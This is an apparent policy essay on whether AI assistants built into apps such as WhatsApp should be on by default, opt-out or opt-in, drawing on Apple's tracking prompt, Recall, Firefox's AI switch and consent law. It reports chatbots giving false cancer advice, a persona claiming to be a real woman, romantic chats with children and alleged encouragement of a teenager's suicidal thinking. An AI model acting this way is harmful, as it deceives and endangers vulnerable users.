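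That person also depends more on the company's standards for accuracy. In one example from the document that Reuters obtained, a chatbot was allowed to tell a user that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because no policy required chatbots to be accurate. The example shows what Meta would tolerate, and a modern chatbot would be unlikely to say this unprompted. Still, an inexperienced user is less likely to check such an answer than one who expects errors.

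No good figures exist on how often inexperienced people act on bad answers from an embedded assistant. Only one in ten Americans over 65 uses Meta AI, and surveys do not record whether it was their first chatbot.

### What an assistant inherits from its host app

A standalone chatbot service can ask people's ages before they start, turn some of them away, and explain what a chatbot is and what it gets wrong. Everyone who uses it has already decided to talk to an AI.

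An embedded assistant reaches everyone with an account in the host app at once, though they signed up for something else, sometimes ten years earlier. They include children who gave a false date of birth to join, older people whose relatives created their accounts, and people who have developed dementia since joining. If the company shows a notice at first use, they see it in the middle of another task. The company does not assess whether the assistant suits a particular person unless it adds a step to do so.

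In practice the difference is smaller, because many standalone services have not used the opportunity well. OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account in 2024, and a child can enter a false age on a new service as easily as on an old one. The European Commission considers self-declared age an inadequate check for protecting minors, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has expressed serious doubts about it where the use of data is high-risk.

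Host apps may have an advantage in estimating users' ages because they know more about them. Snap gives My AI an age group for each user, based on the lower of their declared and inferred ages. Meta could apply its pause on AI characters to suspected teenagers because it also had information about its users. A new chatbot company would have nothing to infer a person's age from until they had used the chatbot for a while.

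These inferences also burden everyone else. The EDPB notes that estimating age may require a company to profile users on a large scale, which can intrude on privacy more than verifying age does. An adult who never wanted the assistant might face an age check because of it. Checking age only when someone first opens the assistant would spare people who never open it.

Age checks do not identify the adults most at risk. A messaging company has no reliable and lawful way to know that a 76-year-old user has had a stroke, and few people would want it to find out. Companies therefore have to protect these users through how the assistant behaves with everyone.

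### People in a mental health crisis

The best available figures on crises come from ChatGPT, a standalone chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 150,000 per 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07%, or 70,000 per 100 million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap.

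OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small errors in its method could change the estimates considerably. The figures count people who revealed a crisis to ChatGPT, whatever its cause, so they do not show that the chatbot made anyone worse. Some of these people may have received useful help.

The rate could easily be lower for an assistant inside a messaging app. Many people open it to ask a quick question about a recipe or a football score, and some open it by mistake. The accident rate assumed earlier implies that about 27% of an embedded assistant's weekly users did not mean to use it. If none of them confided in it and everyone else did so at the ChatGPT rate, the overall rate would be about 0.11%, or 110,000 people per 100 million. If deliberate users also asked mostly practical questions and confided only a tenth as often as ChatGPT's users, the figure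 would be about 11,000.

The rate could also be higher. A person in distress late at night may already be in WhatsApp, looking for a friend who is awake, and the assistant is there when no friend answers. They may also believe the chat is as private as their others. Age, country and culture affect how people talk about suicide, and Meta AI's users differ from ChatGPT's. Meta could calculate the rate from its own records, as OpenAI did, but no comparable public estimate for Meta AI appears to exist.

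Even an accurate rate of users confiding a crisis to a default assistant would not give the number whom the default had put at risk. Some of these users would otherwise have told another chatbot, so the default changed little for them. Others would have told a friend or a helpline, and the assistant may have replaced something better. Others would have told nobody, and for them the assistant may have been an improvement. Researchers would need to know the size of each group to say whether the default had helped or harmed people in crisis overall.

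### How much risk the default adds

Most of the serious harm that families and states have alleged involves people who chose to use a standalone chatbot, often for months. In 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old in Florida sued Character.ai's developer over her son's death, after he became attached to one of its characters. In 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over months of conversation. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. By November 2026, eight states had sued OpenAI over similar allegations about children, according to Bot Mutiny.

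These cases count against the idea that placement is the main danger. The two boys used services that somebody had to seek out, so an off switch in WhatsApp would have made no difference to them. Research on companion chatbots also finds that attachment forms through repeated use. People probably use embedded assistants mostly in brief, casual ways, which gives attachment less time to form.

Lawsuits are a skewed sample, however. A family is more likely to discover hundreds of pages of conversation with ChatGPT than one bad answer in a search bar. Harm from bad medical advice or a misunderstood reply would rarely lead to a lawsuit, because few people would connect it with the assistant. Far more people used ChatGPT than Meta AI, so ChatGPT would probably be the subject of more lawsuits even if the two were equally risky.

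The argument that default placement adds risk is an inference from several well-supported facts. Default placement exposes children and older people to chatbots they did not choose. Some of them are poorly equipped to judge a chatbot, and companies have released assistants before testing them properly. There is no measurement of how many people were harmed who would not have been if they had been left to seek out a chatbot themselves.

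Companies have the data for a rough comparison of users with and without a default assistant. Meta AI arrived in Europe almost a year after its wide release in the United States, and Snap opened My AI to everyone seven weeks after subscribers got it. Each company could compare how often users reported distress, searched for help or contacted support before and after the release, using people who did not yet have the assistant as a control. Deaths and serious injuries are too rare for this method, but it could show whether vulnerable people started using the assistant in large numbers and how their conversations went.

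### Possible benefits, and chats that leave no record

The groups most at risk may also have the most to gain. A teenager who is afraid to ask a parent about an eating disorder can ask an assistant without installing anything. An older person can get a letter from the tax office explained by asking aloud in their own language. Snap told the ICO that My AI responds to questions on certain sensitive subjects with vetted information and self-help resources. A good response like this could reach someone in crisis who would never have searched for a helpline.

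An assistant inside a large app also comes with the app's protections, such as parental supervision, time limits and a way to report problems. A small standalone companion service may have none of them. A child who is going to use a chatbot anyway could be safer with a well-supervised one in a familiar app, and removing it might send the child to a worse one. Nobody knows how many children would switch. The benefit also depends on the assistant being well designed. If the states' allegations and Reuters' reporting are accurate, My AI and Meta's chatbots were not well designed at release.

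Privacy can also conflict with safety, as in WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, which keeps no record of a conversation. Someone ashamed of a symptom may ask about it only if nobody else will see the question. But without a record, parents cannot learn what a child discussed, even through controls that show a teenager's topics, and the company cannot look for patterns of bad advice. Wongbandue's family, and then the public, learned what the persona had told him because his messages remained after his death. Without them, Meta could have attributed the journey to confusion, and nobody could have shown otherwise.

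An automated check could recognise signs of a crisis and display a helpline without storing what the person had written. This would be better than keeping full records of every conversation, which would expose far more people than they protected. WhatsApp already uses a similar check when it summarises messages, with a second model inside the isolated system checking the summary against Meta's standards. Researchers could test a crisis check on invented conversations, but nobody outside the chat would know how well it worked for the people who needed it.

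## Would asking people to opt in protect them better?

The European Commission wants chatbots off by default for minors. If the same rule had covered everyone in spring 2025, Meta would have had to invite WhatsApp users to add its assistant, and anyone who ignored the invitation would have kept the app as it was. Opt-in would have spared those people an unwanted button, but it would have had much less effect on how the assistant treated people who accepted.

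### The case for asking first

If WhatsApp's assistant were opt-in, users who did nothing would not see the blue circle or AI suggestions in the search bar, and could not open the assistant by mistake. To avoid these under opt-out, they would have to know that a setting exists, find it and change it. On X, Beignon and colleagues needed five steps to stop the company from using a person's data to train AI.

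Asking people to opt in also lets them accept the assistant but refuse to have their questions used for training, as Knodel and colleagues recommend. When both are on by default, people who say nothing are treated as having agreed to both.

A company that has to ask people to opt in also has to explain what the feature is for. Meta would have to tell someone who uses WhatsApp to write to her sister why she might want an AI model there. With the assistant on by default, Meta gains users without having to persuade them.

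The company usually writes the opt-in question and can word it to get the answer it wants. Opt-in also protects only the person who answers. If a nephew accepts Meta AI and tags it in the family group, his aunt's question about her medicines still goes to Meta. Protecting her would take a separate rule for shared chats.

### The case for leaving it on

Some people would never look for a chatbot but would be glad to have one. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who runs Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has cited data showing that 83% of the world's population has not used AI, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. A button that is already there lets people try an assistant without first deciding they want one.

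An invitation to turn the assistant on would reach the same people as switching it on by default. In Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, people who had to choose, with no option preselected, agreed to donate almost as often as people who were donors by default. People dismiss pop-ups in a hurry, so an invitation in an app would probably lose a larger share of willing users than the experiment did.

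The better default depends on how many people who want an assistant would fail to accept an invitation to turn it on, and on how much an unwanted assistant bothers everyone else. Suppose that 400 of an app's 1,000 users would like an assistant and 600 would rather not have one. If it is on by default and one in ten of the 600 turns it off, 540 people keep something they do not want. If it is off by default and half of the 400 accept an invitation, 200 people miss something they would have liked. Opt-in is then better only if having an unwanted assistant is at least 37% as bad as missing a wanted one (200 ÷ 540). If a better invitation persuades 90% of the 400, only 40 people miss out and the threshold drops to about 7%. For most people an idle icon is a very small nuisance and could fall below either threshold, but a feature that reads other people's messages probably would not.

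Defenders of default-on integration can also point out that software companies turned on spelling checkers and spam filters without asking, and hardly anyone objects. This is a good argument for similar features. A spelling checker helps with something the person is already writing, and its mistakes are easy to see. Meta AI answers questions on any subject, its mistakes can be hard to spot, and Meta keeps a copy of the question. Word processors also let people turn their spelling checkers off, so the precedent supports including an off switch.

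The remaining objection to opt-in is that people already face too many consent requests. The European Data Protection Board acknowledges that frequent requests cause "click fatigue", and people stop reading them. In *Murky Consent* (2024), Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, cites an estimate that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year. He concludes that express consent cannot work at the scale on which organisations now use personal data.

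Far fewer companies show a person an AI assistant than handle that person's data. If 30 apps each asked someone three questions about AI, answering all 90 at half a minute each would take 45 minutes. The burden would grow quickly if apps asked about every button or asked again after each update.

A single question about all AI features would take less time. Someone who wants no AI can safely refuse everything at once, but agreeing to everything at once is riskier because it covers uses the person has not thought about. Solove gives the example of Netflix, which persuaded Congress in 2012 to let people agree once, for up to two years, to share which videos they watched. The law had previously required a decision for each video. Another legal scholar, William McGeveran, argued that such easy sharing leads people to disclose things they would have kept private if they had stopped to think.

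### What happened when Apple made apps ask

The best measurements of a switch from opt-out to opt-in come from advertising. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission through a standard pop-up before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. If the person refuses, or the app never asks, Apple withholds the code that advertisers use to recognise the device. Previously, apps could track any adult who had not turned on a setting to limit tracking.

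Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, analysed billions of advertisement views in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of views on Apple devices that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. Trackable views sold for 51% more than others, so the researchers estimate that app publishers' advertising revenue from Apple users fell by 21%. Koschella runs an advertising technology company, and outsiders can't easily check these figures because the data are proprietary.

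The 18% is the share of views that can be tracked, not the share of people who said yes when asked. Apps may not ask anyone under 18, some adults block all such requests in their settings, and some apps never ask. Suppose adults account for 90% of views, 80% of those come from people who allow requests, apps ask in 60% of these cases, and 42% of the people they ask agree. The trackable share would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.42, or about 18%.

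The change did not drive developers away. In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) compared Apple's App Store with Google's over 18 months around the change. Fewer new apps appeared on Apple's store at first, but numbers recovered within weeks. Developers moved slightly away from advertising tools and towards payments. The researchers could not see developers' profits and did not study the cost to advertisers, which could be substantial. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, by Aridor, Che and colleagues, found that people clicked 37% less often on the Meta advertisements that the change affected most.

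Requiring opt-in would probably reduce the use of embedded assistants too, but perhaps by less than it reduces tracking. Tracking mainly benefits advertisers, and people who allow it notice little in return. An assistant benefits its user directly, so more people may accept one.

The wording of the request also matters. Apple wrote a standard request for other companies' apps and a different one for its own advertising. Germany's competition authority considered that Apple's own request could encourage people to agree and the other could discourage them, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple forced to restructure ATT*. In August 2026 the authority made Apple's commitments to use neutral designs binding. Apple will remove a warning hand and the word "tracking", and app publishers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, PPC Land (2026) reports. Apple still defends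 its original prompt as "clear, easy-to-understand and effective", according to Euronext. Mobile Dev Memo, which has long criticised the prompt, expects noticeably more people to agree once it changes.

If Meta had to ask WhatsApp users whether they wanted Meta AI, it would be writing a question about its own product, as Apple did for its own advertising, and would have a strong incentive to get people to agree. In an experiment on cookie notices that Kraft and colleagues describe, 40 American participants accepted cookies 55% of the time overall, but 77% of the time when the notice had no button for refusing immediately, which suggests how much design can matter. If an opt-in rule allowed such designs, many people could agree only to make the notice go away.

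### Recall and Firefox

In June 2024, Microsoft made Recall, its tool for searching past activity on a computer, opt-in before any customer had received it. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would stay off unless a person chose it during setup. In response to criticism, the company also strengthened the tool's security by encrypting the search index and requiring people to prove they were present before looking through their snapshots. Recall was still opt-in when Microsoft released it more widely, according to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*.

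In early 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form. The article doesn't say how many people turned Recall on. Opt-in may have kept the number low, but people may also have distrusted Recall after the backlash or not found it useful. Turning it on for everyone would have produced more users without showing that more people wanted it.

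Mozilla left Firefox's AI features available and gave people one place to refuse them. Since Firefox 148, released in February 2026, a switch in the desktop browser's settings has let people block all of its generative AI features, including future ones, and the pop-ups that promote them. According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, people can also choose separately for each feature, such as translation, suggested tab groups or a sidebar chatbot, and updates do not reset their choices. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* describes three settings for a feature. "Available" means that people can see and use it, "Enabled" means that they have opted in, and "Blocked" means that the browser hides it.

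By June 2026, 1% of Firefox users had blocked all AI features and another 3% had turned off some. The Next Web concluded that people wanted the option to block AI but did not want to use it. That may be true of many of them, but people also tend to leave defaults alone, and some may not have heard of the switch in its first four months. Others may not have minded the features enough to block them. The 1% is therefore weak evidence of how many people would have chosen AI if Mozilla had asked.

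Firefox has about 200 million monthly users, so 1% is about two million people who cared enough to find the switch and use it. A company that offers an off switch would probably still lose only a small part of its AI audience. If a similar share of people removed Meta AI from WhatsApp, Meta would keep 99% of its potential audience. WhatsApp users might behave differently, since Mozilla built its switch after complaints from users in its community who were probably more likely than most to use it.

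### When someone else holds the control

Employers can stop Recall from saving snapshots on work computers, but only the person using the computer can turn it on. This division of control is sensible because an employer may have good reasons to keep confidential documents out of a searchable archive, while an employee can rarely refuse an employer's request freely. With Copilot in Word, the organisation makes the whole decision.

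The Recall rule could also suit adults who depend on relatives to manage their accounts. A daughter could block AI characters for her father, ideally with his prior agreement, but could not sign him up for them. In a group chat, the same rule would let any member keep the assistant out. Advanced Chat Privacy comes close, but by default any other member can turn it off.

There appear to be no public figures on how many parents use Meta's controls on teenagers' accounts or what effect the controls have. Apple's tracking rule doesn't depend on parents, because apps may not ask people under 18 for permission to track them, so a child cannot agree by mistake. A similar rule for assistants would protect children whose parents never open the settings, but it would also stop a 17-year-old from choosing a useful tool. How well it worked would depend on how accurately the company could tell who is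 under 18.

### The objection to consent itself

Solove thinks better questions cannot solve the problem. He borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's description of consent as "moral magic", which can turn a trespass into a dinner party. Companies get the benefit of consent when people tap a button, whether or not they understood what they were agreeing to. He calls relying on such choices "privacy self-management", because it leaves individuals to protect themselves by reading notices and changing settings.

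People often can't know enough to make these choices well. Solove writes on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, that after studying privacy for 25 years he still cannot make thoughtful decisions about his own data. To judge one organisation, he would have to question its engineers and review its algorithms and security, then do the same for thousands of others.

Generative AI makes it harder for people to know what they are agreeing to, according to Pistilli and Trevelin. A voice actor may agree to let a company use recordings for audiobooks, but a model trained on them could be used to imitate the actor's voice endorsing a politician. Companies can also infer things that people never disclosed. The American retailer Target once used purchases such as unscented products and vitamins to work out which customers were pregnant. Someone who lets Meta keep her questions about food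 cannot foresee everything the company might learn from them.

Solove also warns that opt-in can make matters worse. A company with a record of people clicking "accept" may feel entitled to do more with their data than one that knows its permission is doubtful. He sees cookie notices as an example, because people click to get rid of them and websites then treat the click as permission.

Apple's prompt, which cut tracking by three quarters in the United States, is evidence that Solove's warning does not apply to every kind of opt-in. The important differences seem to be that refusing took one tap and that Apple withheld the identifier from apps that did not get permission. The drop does not show how companies used the data of people who agreed, so Solove could still be right about them.

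### Duties that apply whoever agreed

Solove proposes that the law should treat most consent to data use as "murky", somewhere between agreement and refusal. It would allow a company to use data only in limited ways, and would come with four duties. He does not write about embedded assistants, but the duties apply to them quite naturally:

- The company must obtain consent properly, using stronger methods as the risk rises. It could let people opt out of low-risk uses, but would have to ask first about greater risks and slow people down before the most serious ones.
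- It must not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect. Solove's own example is a company that adds a line about AI training to its privacy notice. Using a question about medicines to choose advertisements could fail the same test.
- It must put people's interests before its own, as a trustee must. An assistant that recommended a product because the seller had paid would be hard to defend under this duty of loyalty.
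- It must not expose people or society to unreasonable risk. Solove points out that people can agree to become firefighters but cannot agree to buy tainted food. No one's agreement could then justify a chatbot that held romantic conversations with a child.

These duties would protect people whom opt-in misses. Meta would owe them to the woman asking about her medicines even if she had never seen a notice. A man with impaired judgement would not have to read small print to be protected from a chatbot that claimed to be a real woman.

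In *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (2024), Stacy-Ann Elvy, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, agrees with much of this but thinks Solove gives up on consent too early. She argues that a company that relies on consent should obtain valid consent whatever the risk. She also finds the line between low and high risk unclear. That line is especially hard to draw for an assistant that answers questions on any subject.

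Elvy thinks courts can already tell better forms of agreement from worse ones. In disputes over online contracts, American judges examine what a person saw on the screen and what they did. In 2022 a federal appeals court noted that courts are more reluctant to enforce terms when a company treats mere use of its website as acceptance. Judges could examine the screen that introduces an assistant in the same way. This would help expose misleading designs, but it would not solve the problem Solove raises, that people can see a clear screen and still be unable to judge the consequences.

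The duties Solove proposes depend on someone enforcing them. Companies would first decide what counted as reasonable, and regulators or courts would correct them later, case by case. He thinks this uncertainty is useful because it should make companies careful. It could also make them withdraw good features, or change nothing if regulators rarely acted. An opt-in rule is easier to check, since anyone can install an app and see whether the assistant is on.

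### Why duties do not replace a right to refuse

A duty of care protects people from harm, but many people who want to remove an assistant do not claim that it harms them. They may find it distracting, object to the energy AI uses or prefer to write their own messages. Even if Meta AI were perfectly safe and loyal, it would still be in their chat list, and no regulator could find the company in breach of its duty. These people need a control that lets them remove the assistant.

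Solove wants to preserve individual choice. If the government decided every use of data in advance, he writes, it would control too much and override people who willingly trade their data for a service. He considers the ability to withdraw consent essential because it guarantees "a way out" even when the original agreement was doubtful. His argument concerns data, but an off switch gives people a similar way out of a feature. He would probably accept opt-out for a harmless button but demand more before an assistant used someone's messages.

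The right to refuse helps people who do not want to use the assistant, but it does not replace the duties that protect those who do. Firefox's figures suggest that most people will never change the setting, and some who turn the assistant on will be children or people in a crisis.

### Four arrangements compared

A company can offer no off switch, let people opt out, ask them to opt in, or let them choose whose assistant they use. Firefox's Smart Window, in beta in June 2026, is an example of the last, letting people run ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or a privately hosted model in the browser, according to The Next Web. eWeek's *Firefox to Give Users Full Control Over AI Features* reports that Mozilla had announced it as an opt-in feature, so people first choose whether to have an assistant and then which one.

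| Arrangement | What the user gets | What it costs | Harms it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No off switch (Meta AI in WhatsApp) | Immediate access; can leave the assistant unused | People who object keep it; some open it by mistake | Almost all, including unwanted exposure, misuse of data and bad answers |
| Opt-out (Firefox's AI controls) | Immediate access and a way to remove it | People have to find the setting; the company has to maintain it | Exposure of people who never find the setting; misuse of data and bad answers for those who stay |
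| Opt-in (Recall) | Nothing changes until they agree | One more question; some willing people miss out | Misuse of data, bad answers and dependence after they agree; friends who share their words |
| Choice of assistant (Smart Window) | Their preferred model, perhaps one that keeps less data | A harder decision; more companies to assess | Unwanted exposure, unless "none" is a choice; bad answers; friends who share their words |

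Adding an opt-out where there is no off switch is the easiest change to justify. If people must opt in instead, some who would have been willing to use the assistant will miss the invitation and lose out. That loss is worth accepting when the feature reads other people's messages or acts without a request, because the people it affects may never have seen a setting. For adults using a chat window that waits for a question, a clear opt-out is probably enough.

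Choosing between assistants is most useful to people who already know how they differ. WhatsApp users in Europe can again write to rival assistants, but someone who has never used a chatbot has little basis for preferring one. She could protect her data by picking a service that kept none of it.
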